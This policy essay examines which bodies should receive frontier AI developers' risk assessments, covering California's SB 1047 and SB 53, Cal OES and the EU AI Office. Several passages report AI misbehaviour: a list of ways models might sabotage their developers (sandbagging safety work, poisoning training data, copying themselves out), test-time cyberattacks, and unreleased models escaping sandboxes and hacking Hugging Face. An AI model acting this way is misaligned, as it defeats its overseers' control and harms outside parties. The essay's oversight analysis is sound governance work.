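# Which body should receive frontier AI developers' risk assessments, and why it matters

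## What the risk assessments contain and what depends on who receives them

A frontier AI risk assessment is a document in which a company that trains the most capable AI models judges, with evidence, how likely those models are to contribute to severe harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or an AI system that works against the people running it. Companies first wrote these assessments voluntarily. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require them to assess these risks and report their findings, but the laws differ on who should receive the findings. The choice matters because the company is assessing itself, and the recipient may be the only outsider able to notice if the assessment is wrong.

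The US laws call these companies frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put their number in the United States at five to ten and the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. State laws identify them by whether they use more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train a model, and place heavier duties on those whose revenue also passes a threshold. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold. Such a threshold can therefore leave a capable model without a risk assessment.

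### How a developer assesses a risk

The developer starts with a threat model, which is a description of how its model could help cause a particular harm. It then tests whether the model has the ability this would require. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers founded, covers tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for advanced cyberattacks, and for some kinds of autonomous behaviour. A test may be a virology exam, a set of hacking exercises, or a trial that compares people working with and without the model. Next, the developer attacks the safeguards, or pays others to attack them, to see whether they hold. Last, it judges how much risk remains. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar sequence for its own models, ending in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

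Each step leaves room for error. In the testing step, a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, admitted in an October 2024 entry in its public log of safety policy changes that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The company thought the resulting error was probably small, but a reader who saw only the scores could not have judged its size.

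Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to about a hundred pages, shows the whole procedure. One of the four risks it covers is that individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, had a high level of knowledge in biology and chemistry, and that Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had noticeably less. It therefore gave Opus 4.6 stronger protection, with filters that scan conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the filters, manual vetting of users exempt from them, and controls against theft of the model. Sonnet 4's lighter protection was mainly training to refuse harmful requests and a channel for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

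That rating is expressed in words rather than as a probability, and it depends heavily on the safeguards working as the company described them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a disclosure in the next edition, published in August 2026, that the filters had not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic therefore issued the February rating while one of the safeguards behind it was off for a whole class of users. Whether or not anyone at Anthropic knew this in February, a reader of the public document could hardly have known.

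The company also has the most at stake in the final judgement. Anthropic rates both how much its own models add to the danger from other developers and how large the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company can look harmless by the first measure even when the industry looks dangerous by the second. In February Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test", in part because staying in business let it do other beneficial things. The argument may be right, but few companies would reach the opposite conclusion about themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, praises the reports' transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

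### Documents that resemble a risk assessment

Three other documents often accompany the assessment, and laws frequently require developers to send them to different recipients. One is a safety framework, the developer's standing statement of how it will assess and limit severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, is an example, and the company produces its risk reports under that policy. A reader can learn from a framework what a developer intends to do if it finds a dangerous ability, but not whether it has found one.

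Developers publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. Under the state laws, the report includes a summary of the risk assessments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers in California can meet this duty with system cards or model cards, the technical descriptions of new models that many of them already publish.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company whether these were the only such cases in the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. Such incidents also inform later risk assessments. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026),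 the company cited its recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August. A body that receives only incident reports won't see why the failure had seemed unlikely. If it receives only assessments, it may wait months for a corrected one.

Under California's SB 53, developers post the framework and the transparency report on their own websites but send risk assessments and incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). In Europe, developers who have signed the EU's Code of Practice give a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before a model goes on the market.

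### Full, redacted, summary and aggregated versions

"Receiving the assessment" can mean four things. The full version is the text that the developer's own leadership reads, and even that condenses a larger body of evidence. When METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined part of Anthropic's February report, the company also gave it a separate file. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the file's contents: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and details of a survey of how staff used the model.

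A redacted version is the same text with passages removed. METR had earlier seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public edition of the section under review, and the public contents list includes an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]". Readers can at least see that something is missing and roughly where. The usual grounds for redaction are trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives for safety frameworks in that state.

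A summary leaves no such gaps. Its author chooses what to include, and can reduce ten pages of doubt to an adjective or omit them entirely. Some summaries accompany the full text. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes safety reports and condenses them in its model cards, so a sceptical reader can compare the two. Other summaries come without the full text. For models in internal use, the developer submits a summary to Cal OES in confidence, according to the official digest of SB 53 on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation.

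An aggregated version combines several developers' information, normally without names. An agency might publish that half of the developers it oversees had found a certain dangerous ability in their newest models. Aggregation can reveal a trend that no single assessment shows. But with only five to ten companies in the field, an informed reader could often guess which one a striking figure came from. Comparing developers also shows where each stands relative to the others, which one company's assessment alone would not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some idea of this, although it names the companies and draws on public material and a survey instead of confidential assessments. Its expert panel graded nine developers on how they assess risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and four failed.

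### Models that stay inside the company

A public release is a crude check on a risk assessment. Within days, customers, academics, rivals and hostile users are probing the model, and somebody is likely to find out if the developer has badly misjudged it. An internal-use assessment covers a model that the company runs for its own purposes, whether or not it ever goes on sale, so there is no such check unless the model is released.

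Developers' internal use of their models is also dangerous. Anthropic's February report listed eight ways a model might sabotage the organisation using it, most of which involve a developer's own systems. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the data that will train its successors, or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it did with its other frontier models, so these dangers began before customers had access.

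Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal system that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the company's best model at that point. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, but Anthropic had no plans to release it, so outsiders could not test it. The company also said that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

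Laws that require disclosure only when a model is released do not cover models used only inside the company. Anthropic aims to publish a risk report every three to six months, but a model can do a great deal of work between reports. The Future of Life Institute's panel urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

Outsiders sometimes see a company's internal risk report, on terms the company sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but readers have to trust that it would act the same way next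 time.

### The candidate recipients and three tests

The assessments could go to four main types of recipient. An executive agency, such as Cal OES or the AI Office, is part of the government and may have the power to investigate or punish. An independent board or auditor is separate from both the developer and the government of the day; some US proposals would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to do this work. The public receives an assessment through publication, and in practice researchers, journalists, investors and competitors read it first. A legislature would receive it through its members or a committee, perhaps with help from an audit office such as the US Government Accountability Office, which examines the executive and reports to Congress. A law can also combine recipients, with the full text going to one and a summary to another.

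Possible recipients can be compared by how vulnerable they are to capture and to political control. Capture is a recipient's drift towards serving the companies it oversees, and it can happen without corruption. A body that depends on developers for access, for explanations of difficult material and perhaps for its staff's next jobs has reasons to read their assessments generously. Political control occurs when the government of the day uses the recipient's information for its own ends or conceals it. Protecting against one can increase exposure to the other. For example, close supervision by ministers may make officials harder for a company to win over, but it may also make them easier for the ministers to silence.

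The second test is how much sensitive information a recipient can keep secure, and how much its ability to check the assessment would suffer if it received less. A candid risk assessment may show how to get around a bioweapons filter or help someone steal the company's models. It may also contain commercial secrets. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, but the passages a developer most wants to withhold may also be the ones a checker most needs.

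The third test, political usability, is about what the recipient can do with the assessment. The recipient first has to understand it, which can be hard. The August report ran to 186 pages, and thezvi, a blogger who follows these companies closely, found many of its claims "hard to evaluate as an outsider" (*Anthropic Risk Report*). Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the government's lack of technical expertise. A recipient that understands the assessment may still have no right to speak about it or no power to act on it. The recipient also needs the assessment early enough to act. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily by the day the public could first read about it, so a body meant to decide whether that use should begin would have needed the assessment sooner.

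## How California changed the recipient between SB 1047 and SB 53

California's lawmakers changed their minds several times about who should receive a developer's risk assessments. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier AI: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. Successive drafts sent the assessments to a new specialist division of state government, then to the Attorney General, then to the public, and finally, for models in internal use, to Cal OES. The drafts make a useful case study because one state tried several answers within eighteen months, and because some of the people who asked for changes explained their reasons in writing.

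| Version | Risk assessments | Safety protocol or framework | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, within 72 hours | As appropriate |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | The division, now under a five-member board | The division | The division, within 72 hours | Auditor's certificate from 2028 |
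| SB 1047, as passed | Attorney General | Public, with redactions; full text to the Attorney General on request | Attorney General, within 72 hours | Yearly from 2026, with a redacted public report |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Attorney General, within 15 days | Yearly from 2030 |
| SB 53, as enacted | Released models: public summary. Internal use: confidential summary to Cal OES | Public, with redactions | Cal OES, within 15 days | None |

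### A specialist division, then a board above it

SB 1047 first proposed the Frontier Model Division, a new unit inside the California Department of Technology, as the recipient. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, a developer would have to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer would certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it to the division with its reasons.

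A developer that could not make the determination had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down, and give the division its safety and security protocol, which SB 53 calls a framework. After training the model, the developer had to test it. If it could then make the determination, it had to send the division its methods and results. Otherwise, it had to certify its compliance every year, with details of the risks.

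The division would also review the certifications, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, accredit outside assessors and publish incident reports with names removed. When asked, it would give the Legislature technical advice on AI bills. Legislators had no right to see the assessments under this draft, but they could have consulted the people who read them.

By June the division had moved to the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the Department of Technology, and an Assembly committee put a Board of Frontier Models above it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a five-member board. The Governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one each.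 The committee presented its amendments as clarifying and strengthening the bill. They also gave legislators a say in who supervised the division, which the earlier draft had placed inside an ordinary executive department.

Under the June version, the division could charge developers a fee for each certification to cover its costs. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill. The committee answered that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", since they applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power to train and developers already claimed to carry out similar assessments.

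### The amendments of August 2024

In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) asked for the division to be abolished. The company said it would support the bill only if the committee accepted its changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that good practice in AI safety was still being researched, so officials could easily require the wrong measures. It wanted developers to decide what went into their protocols and to face liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This would leave the division with no standards to enforce and little else to do.

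In its letter, Anthropic also said the division would have a vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models, and warned of the harm it might do "depending on its opinions or political agenda". A company that expects to be regulated has an interest in saying this, but the worry about political control is reasonable. Anthropic proposed that developers publish redacted versions of their protocols and keep a copy for five years instead of filing them with the division, so no official would have routinely received the full text. The company also asked for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

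Wiener accepted part of this. On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described as a response to various stakeholders, including Anthropic. The bill's sponsors included the center's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel. The amendments removed the division because, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency would take over the division's main remaining tasks: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors.

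According to Calvin, publication partly replaced the division, so opponents of a new regulator helped bring about more public disclosure. Developers would have sent the division their full protocols and audit reports. Instead, they would publish redacted versions of both, send those versions to the Attorney General and show the Attorney General the full text on request. The auditors would see unredacted material and were meant to help prevent excessive redaction.

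The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to send their risk assessment to the Attorney General, but not to publish it. The assessment was part of a statement of compliance, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The statement had to assess the nature and size of the harms the model could reasonably cause, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. It was due within 30 days after the developer first released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, so the Attorney General would have learned even about models that a company used only internally, though up to a month after that use began. Yearly updates were due only while the model was in commercial or public use.

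The Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It would have approved the agency's regulations, but developers would not have sent it their assessments. Its members would have been barred from taking instructions from anyone or holding a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But whoever appointed a member could have dismissed them without cause, and the Governor would have appointed five of the nine. A governor who disliked the board's decisions could therefore have dismissed a majority of its members, although the Senate would have had to confirm their replacements.

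Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It was uneasy that some of the division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency instead of being removed. The agency's rules would bind private auditors, who would have to check compliance with everything in the bill, including its broad duty of "reasonable care". The Attorney General could also still ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. The company was much more positive about disclosure, saying that the public and lawmakers had no way to check whether developers followed their safety plans or what their tests had found.

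Other opponents said less about the recipient. ThePrint reported that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments in a letter of 19 August to the Speaker of the Assembly, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

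Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In the passages of his message that the Assembly's privacy committee later reproduced, he did not object to the Attorney General or the board reading the assessments. The veto therefore gives little reason to prefer one recipient over another.

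### From publication to confidential summaries

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its June 2025 report, the group compared the AI industry with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group argued that AI companies likewise know the most about their own models and should make that information accessible to policymakers and outside experts.

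Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines, and his press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The rewrite made the public the main recipient of risk assessments. According to the July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have to publish the results of their risk assessments when they released a model and, if the release posed a catastrophic risk, their reasons for going ahead. They would also publish their assessments of internal use, on a schedule they chose and with redactions where necessary. Incident reports would go to the Attorney General.

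The committee added yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would start in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee then passed the bill 10–0.

Amendments dated 5 September removed much of this. The same committee held another hearing six days later, and the September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. According to that analysis, the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits, although the committee noted that these had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would now send confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments to Cal OES instead of publishing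 the assessments. For released models, they would publish summaries of the assessments and their results. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

The same round of amendments redirected incident reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES, though the committee did not list this among the concessions. The change may be important because voters elect the Attorney General separately from the Governor, whereas Cal OES is part of the Governor's office. The Attorney General kept the power to sue, so one body would receive the reports and another would enforce the law.

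The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that Cal OES would have to protect the information from criminals and foreign adversaries. A store of several developers' assessments would be an attractive target. But in the passage the groups cited, the working group also said that developers could publish general details of risks without undermining security. The passage supports keeping specific weaknesses confidential, but not withholding a general account from the public, let alone from a state agency.

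Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill. By then, California legislators had written two of the company's July 2024 requests into legislation. Developers would publish a redacted framework without filing the full text with a regulator, and they would have 15 days to report most incidents, whereas SB 1047 had kept the 72-hour limit.

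### What Cal OES may do with the summaries

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The section does not specify what a summary must contain or give Cal OES the right to ask for the full assessment.

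Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to provide a confidential way to submit the summaries and to restrict them to "personnel with a specific need to know". Cal OES must also review the incident reports that developers send, but the section does not require it to review the summaries. Cal OES could comply with these provisions by storing a summary securely without anyone assessing it.

The same difference appears in the rules on sharing. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but this power does not mention internal-use summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report, which covers only critical safety incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form. The Attorney General will produce a similar report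 on employees' disclosures. Legislators are therefore not due to receive even an anonymous, aggregated account of what developers have concluded about their internally used models.

The omission of internal-use assessments from the sharing power was probably deliberate. The next subdivision explicitly exempts incident reports, employees' reports and internal-use assessments from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government records. The drafters therefore had internal-use assessments in mind when they wrote the exemption.

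However, this omission does not itself prohibit sharing. A legislative committee could ask Cal OES for a briefing or try to compel one, and a court might conclude that legislators have a need to know. Cal OES could respond that the law limits access and gives it no express power to share. The Legislature justified secrecy by finding that publishing these documents might endanger people or hamper officials dealing with an incident, but that does not explain why legislators should not receive an overview of the summaries. For incidents, the law addresses the same danger by requiring Cal OES to omit trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its annual report.

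Even the incident reports may not reach legislators. CalMatters reported in December 2025 that they would be shared with members of the Legislature and Newsom, but the statute doesn't require this. Officials "may" share the reports after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets and security. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so legislators could learn something about internal models, but only after a failure.

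The split between Cal OES and the Attorney General also makes SB 53 harder to enforce. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to send a compliant summary or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law does not expressly allow Cal OES to share the summaries with the Attorney General. Checking whether a summary was misleading would also require comparing it with the full assessment, which stays with the company. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted protocols and audit reports on request. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years but includes no similar right of access, so the Attorney General would probably need to open an investigation or go to court.

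Incident reports may get a new recipient without another state law. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, even if that document does not require any report to the state. A developer could then choose to follow the federal rules instead of California's. This option applies to the duties in section 22757.13, so the duty to send internal-use summaries, which is in section 22757.12, would appear to remain.

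### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries through a secure portal. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES, so the documents at least go to a body that deals with computer security.

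Cal OES has a poor record of finishing its reports on what the state should learn from disaster responses on time. A California legislative analysis of a 2026 bill found 23 of these reports still in progress, some dating back to 2017. SB 53 relies on the same office to write up AI incidents every year, though disaster reviews are different work from AI oversight and probably need information from many more organisations. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they received.

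The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came in February. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, believed OpenAI had broken the law by violating its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI's commitments were public, whereas no outsider could make a similar complaint about a confidential internal-use summary.

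Events in July exposed a larger gap in the disclosure rules. Two unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the Hugging Face attack had not triggered any disclosure rule.

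This is partly because late changes to SB 53 narrowed its definition of a critical safety incident. Under the enacted text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it meets the law's high thresholds. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this clearly makes a catastrophe more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2025 draft also included a loss of control that damaged property, so it might have covered the attack if Hugging Face suffered a financial loss. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a report within 72 hours of any incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

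If OpenAI assessed the risks of using these models internally, Cal OES may have received a summary. The public cannot find out whether it did through a records request, and legislators have no clear right to know. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI announced it.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener considered the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, noted that it was unusual for a company to request more rules. Extending the law to these models would not by itself let Cal OES share the internal-use summaries more widely.

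Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight".

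These choices may have effects beyond California. New York's governor has credited SB 53 as the basis for her state's RAISE Act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report that Cuéllar co-wrote, argues that how California implements its law will influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Cal OES's annual incident reports begin in January 2027. The first need not include the Hugging Face attack if, as The Next Web's account implies, the attack was not a critical safety incident under the law.

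## The case for an executive regulator

Advocates of an executive regulator want a standing agency whose specialists can read a technical file, compare it with other developers' files, demand missing information and order a remedy. Cal OES belongs to the executive branch of California's government but has little of this capacity. Officials need to understand a risk assessment to know what to ask next, and they need the power to act on any danger they find. An auditor might read the file just as well, and a legislative committee might ask tougher questions in public, but neither could normally take a model off the market.

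*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the power to demand documents as the foundation of the AI Office's other powers, because without reliable information the Office cannot tell whether developers are meeting their obligations. Christoph also sees an advantage in having one central body. The European Commission, the EU's executive, fines AI developers itself, whereas 27 national authorities enforce the EU's privacy law, and critics say that some of them lack resources and apply the law inconsistently.

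Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related case in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

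The EU has come closest to building such an agency with its AI Office. Developers report to the office under the AI Act, a law that applies to every developer placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, and under a voluntary Code of Practice, which they can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the detailed reporting steps are in the Code.

### From the safety framework to the Model Report

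A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues requires a signatory to approve its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

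| Document | When the AI Office receives it | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, and each update | Within five business days of the company approving it | None |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith | Only those that national security laws require |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company approving it | Only those that national security laws require |
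| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved | Those that other EU law requires |

The framework gives the AI Office some warning of riskier models. Signatories use it to define levels of risk and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. An agency that holds several of these forecasts can see whether developers expect to reach a dangerous level at about the same time, and which of them have no plan for it, though any one company's forecast may be little more than a guess.

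The Model Report contains the risk assessment. The developer must justify in detail its view that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also supply all the test results relevant to those risks and explain how it ran each test and drew out the model's abilities. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and many more if the AI Office asks.

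A specialist who reads the samples might notice that a low score came from weak testing. But a rare, serious failure could easily be missing from only five samples, so the right to request more is probably more valuable than the five-sample minimum.

Signatories must also attach any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explain why they used none. They describe how they expect to develop the model over the next six months and report technical changes that could affect risk in general, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow. Because every signatory answers the same questions, officials can compare the answers. If one developer finds its safeguards adequate but a rival tested similar safeguards harder and broke them, officials may find the first developer's conclusion less convincing.

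The timing is less helpful to the AI Office. The Code does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office to read the Model Report before releasing the model, so officials will often be reading about a model that people are already using. If the developer uses the extra 15 business days, it must immediately provide an interim report giving its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risks, but the test results can arrive three weeks after the release.

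A company may not have to write a Model Report for a model it keeps internal, because the duty begins when a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code are still expected to assess risks throughout development. A Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model to build or test other models, and outline how more advanced models may differ from current ones. The AI Office might therefore learn something about a system like Anthropic's Model 2 from the report on a model already on the market, but it would not routinely receive the full assessment of Model 2.

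Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reason to believe its justification no longer holds, such as after a serious incident, a near miss, a new ability, or evidence that the original tests were misleading. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models on the market, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier one. If the Code's rules had applied to Anthropic's February report, the discovery that filters had been off for contractors would probably have required an update.

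The developer keeps further records for at least ten years and hands them over on request. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the tests and the safeguards. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable right to obtain the records that support a summary.

### The public summary and the confidential file

The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but the developer need not publish one for a model that meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier model. California requires a public summary for each new frontier model, so the EU arrangement is less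 transparent in this respect.

Defenders of an executive regulator can reply that secrecy allows the AI Office to ask for an unredacted text. A developer that knows its rivals and enemies will read a document has good reason to remove the most informative passages. The Code therefore places everything that signatories send to the AI Office under Article 78 of the Act, which covers confidentiality. According to Dataconomy, Article 78 requires authorities to justify their requests legally, handle the data securely and protect trade secrets and source code.

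The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets further rules for documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. The Commission generally may not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, but it can make a company justify its claim to secrecy document by document. It can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. The company then has at least a week to object, after which the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and release the information. So a developer cannot keep a passage secret just by marking it confidential, although the institution running the investigation decides whether to release it.

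As an exception to full access, a signatory may redact a Model Report where national security laws that apply to it require this. The Code does not limit those laws to European ones. Most frontier developers are American, so a US secrecy order could limit how much of an assessment EU officials see.

### Duties on signatories and powers over everyone

The Code's five-day deadline for frameworks and its requirements for the contents of a Model Report apply only to companies that have signed it. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. But the Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, document the model and report serious incidents. A company that has not signed must show in another way that it meets these requirements.

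The Commission has said it will place more trust in developers that sign the Code, while those that don't can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the fines are for breaking the Act. A signatory that sent its Model Report late would therefore face a penalty only if the Commission found that it had also broken the Act.

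The AI Office's powers apply to both groups. Under Article 91, it can require developers to provide documents and information, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to answer or gives a misleading reply. If the information is not enough, or if an official panel of scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

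The implementing act, in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission demand access for such an evaluation to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it. Evaluators can receive any level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and can inspect and alter the model's internal state while using it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which could otherwise show the company which weaknesses they had found or missed.

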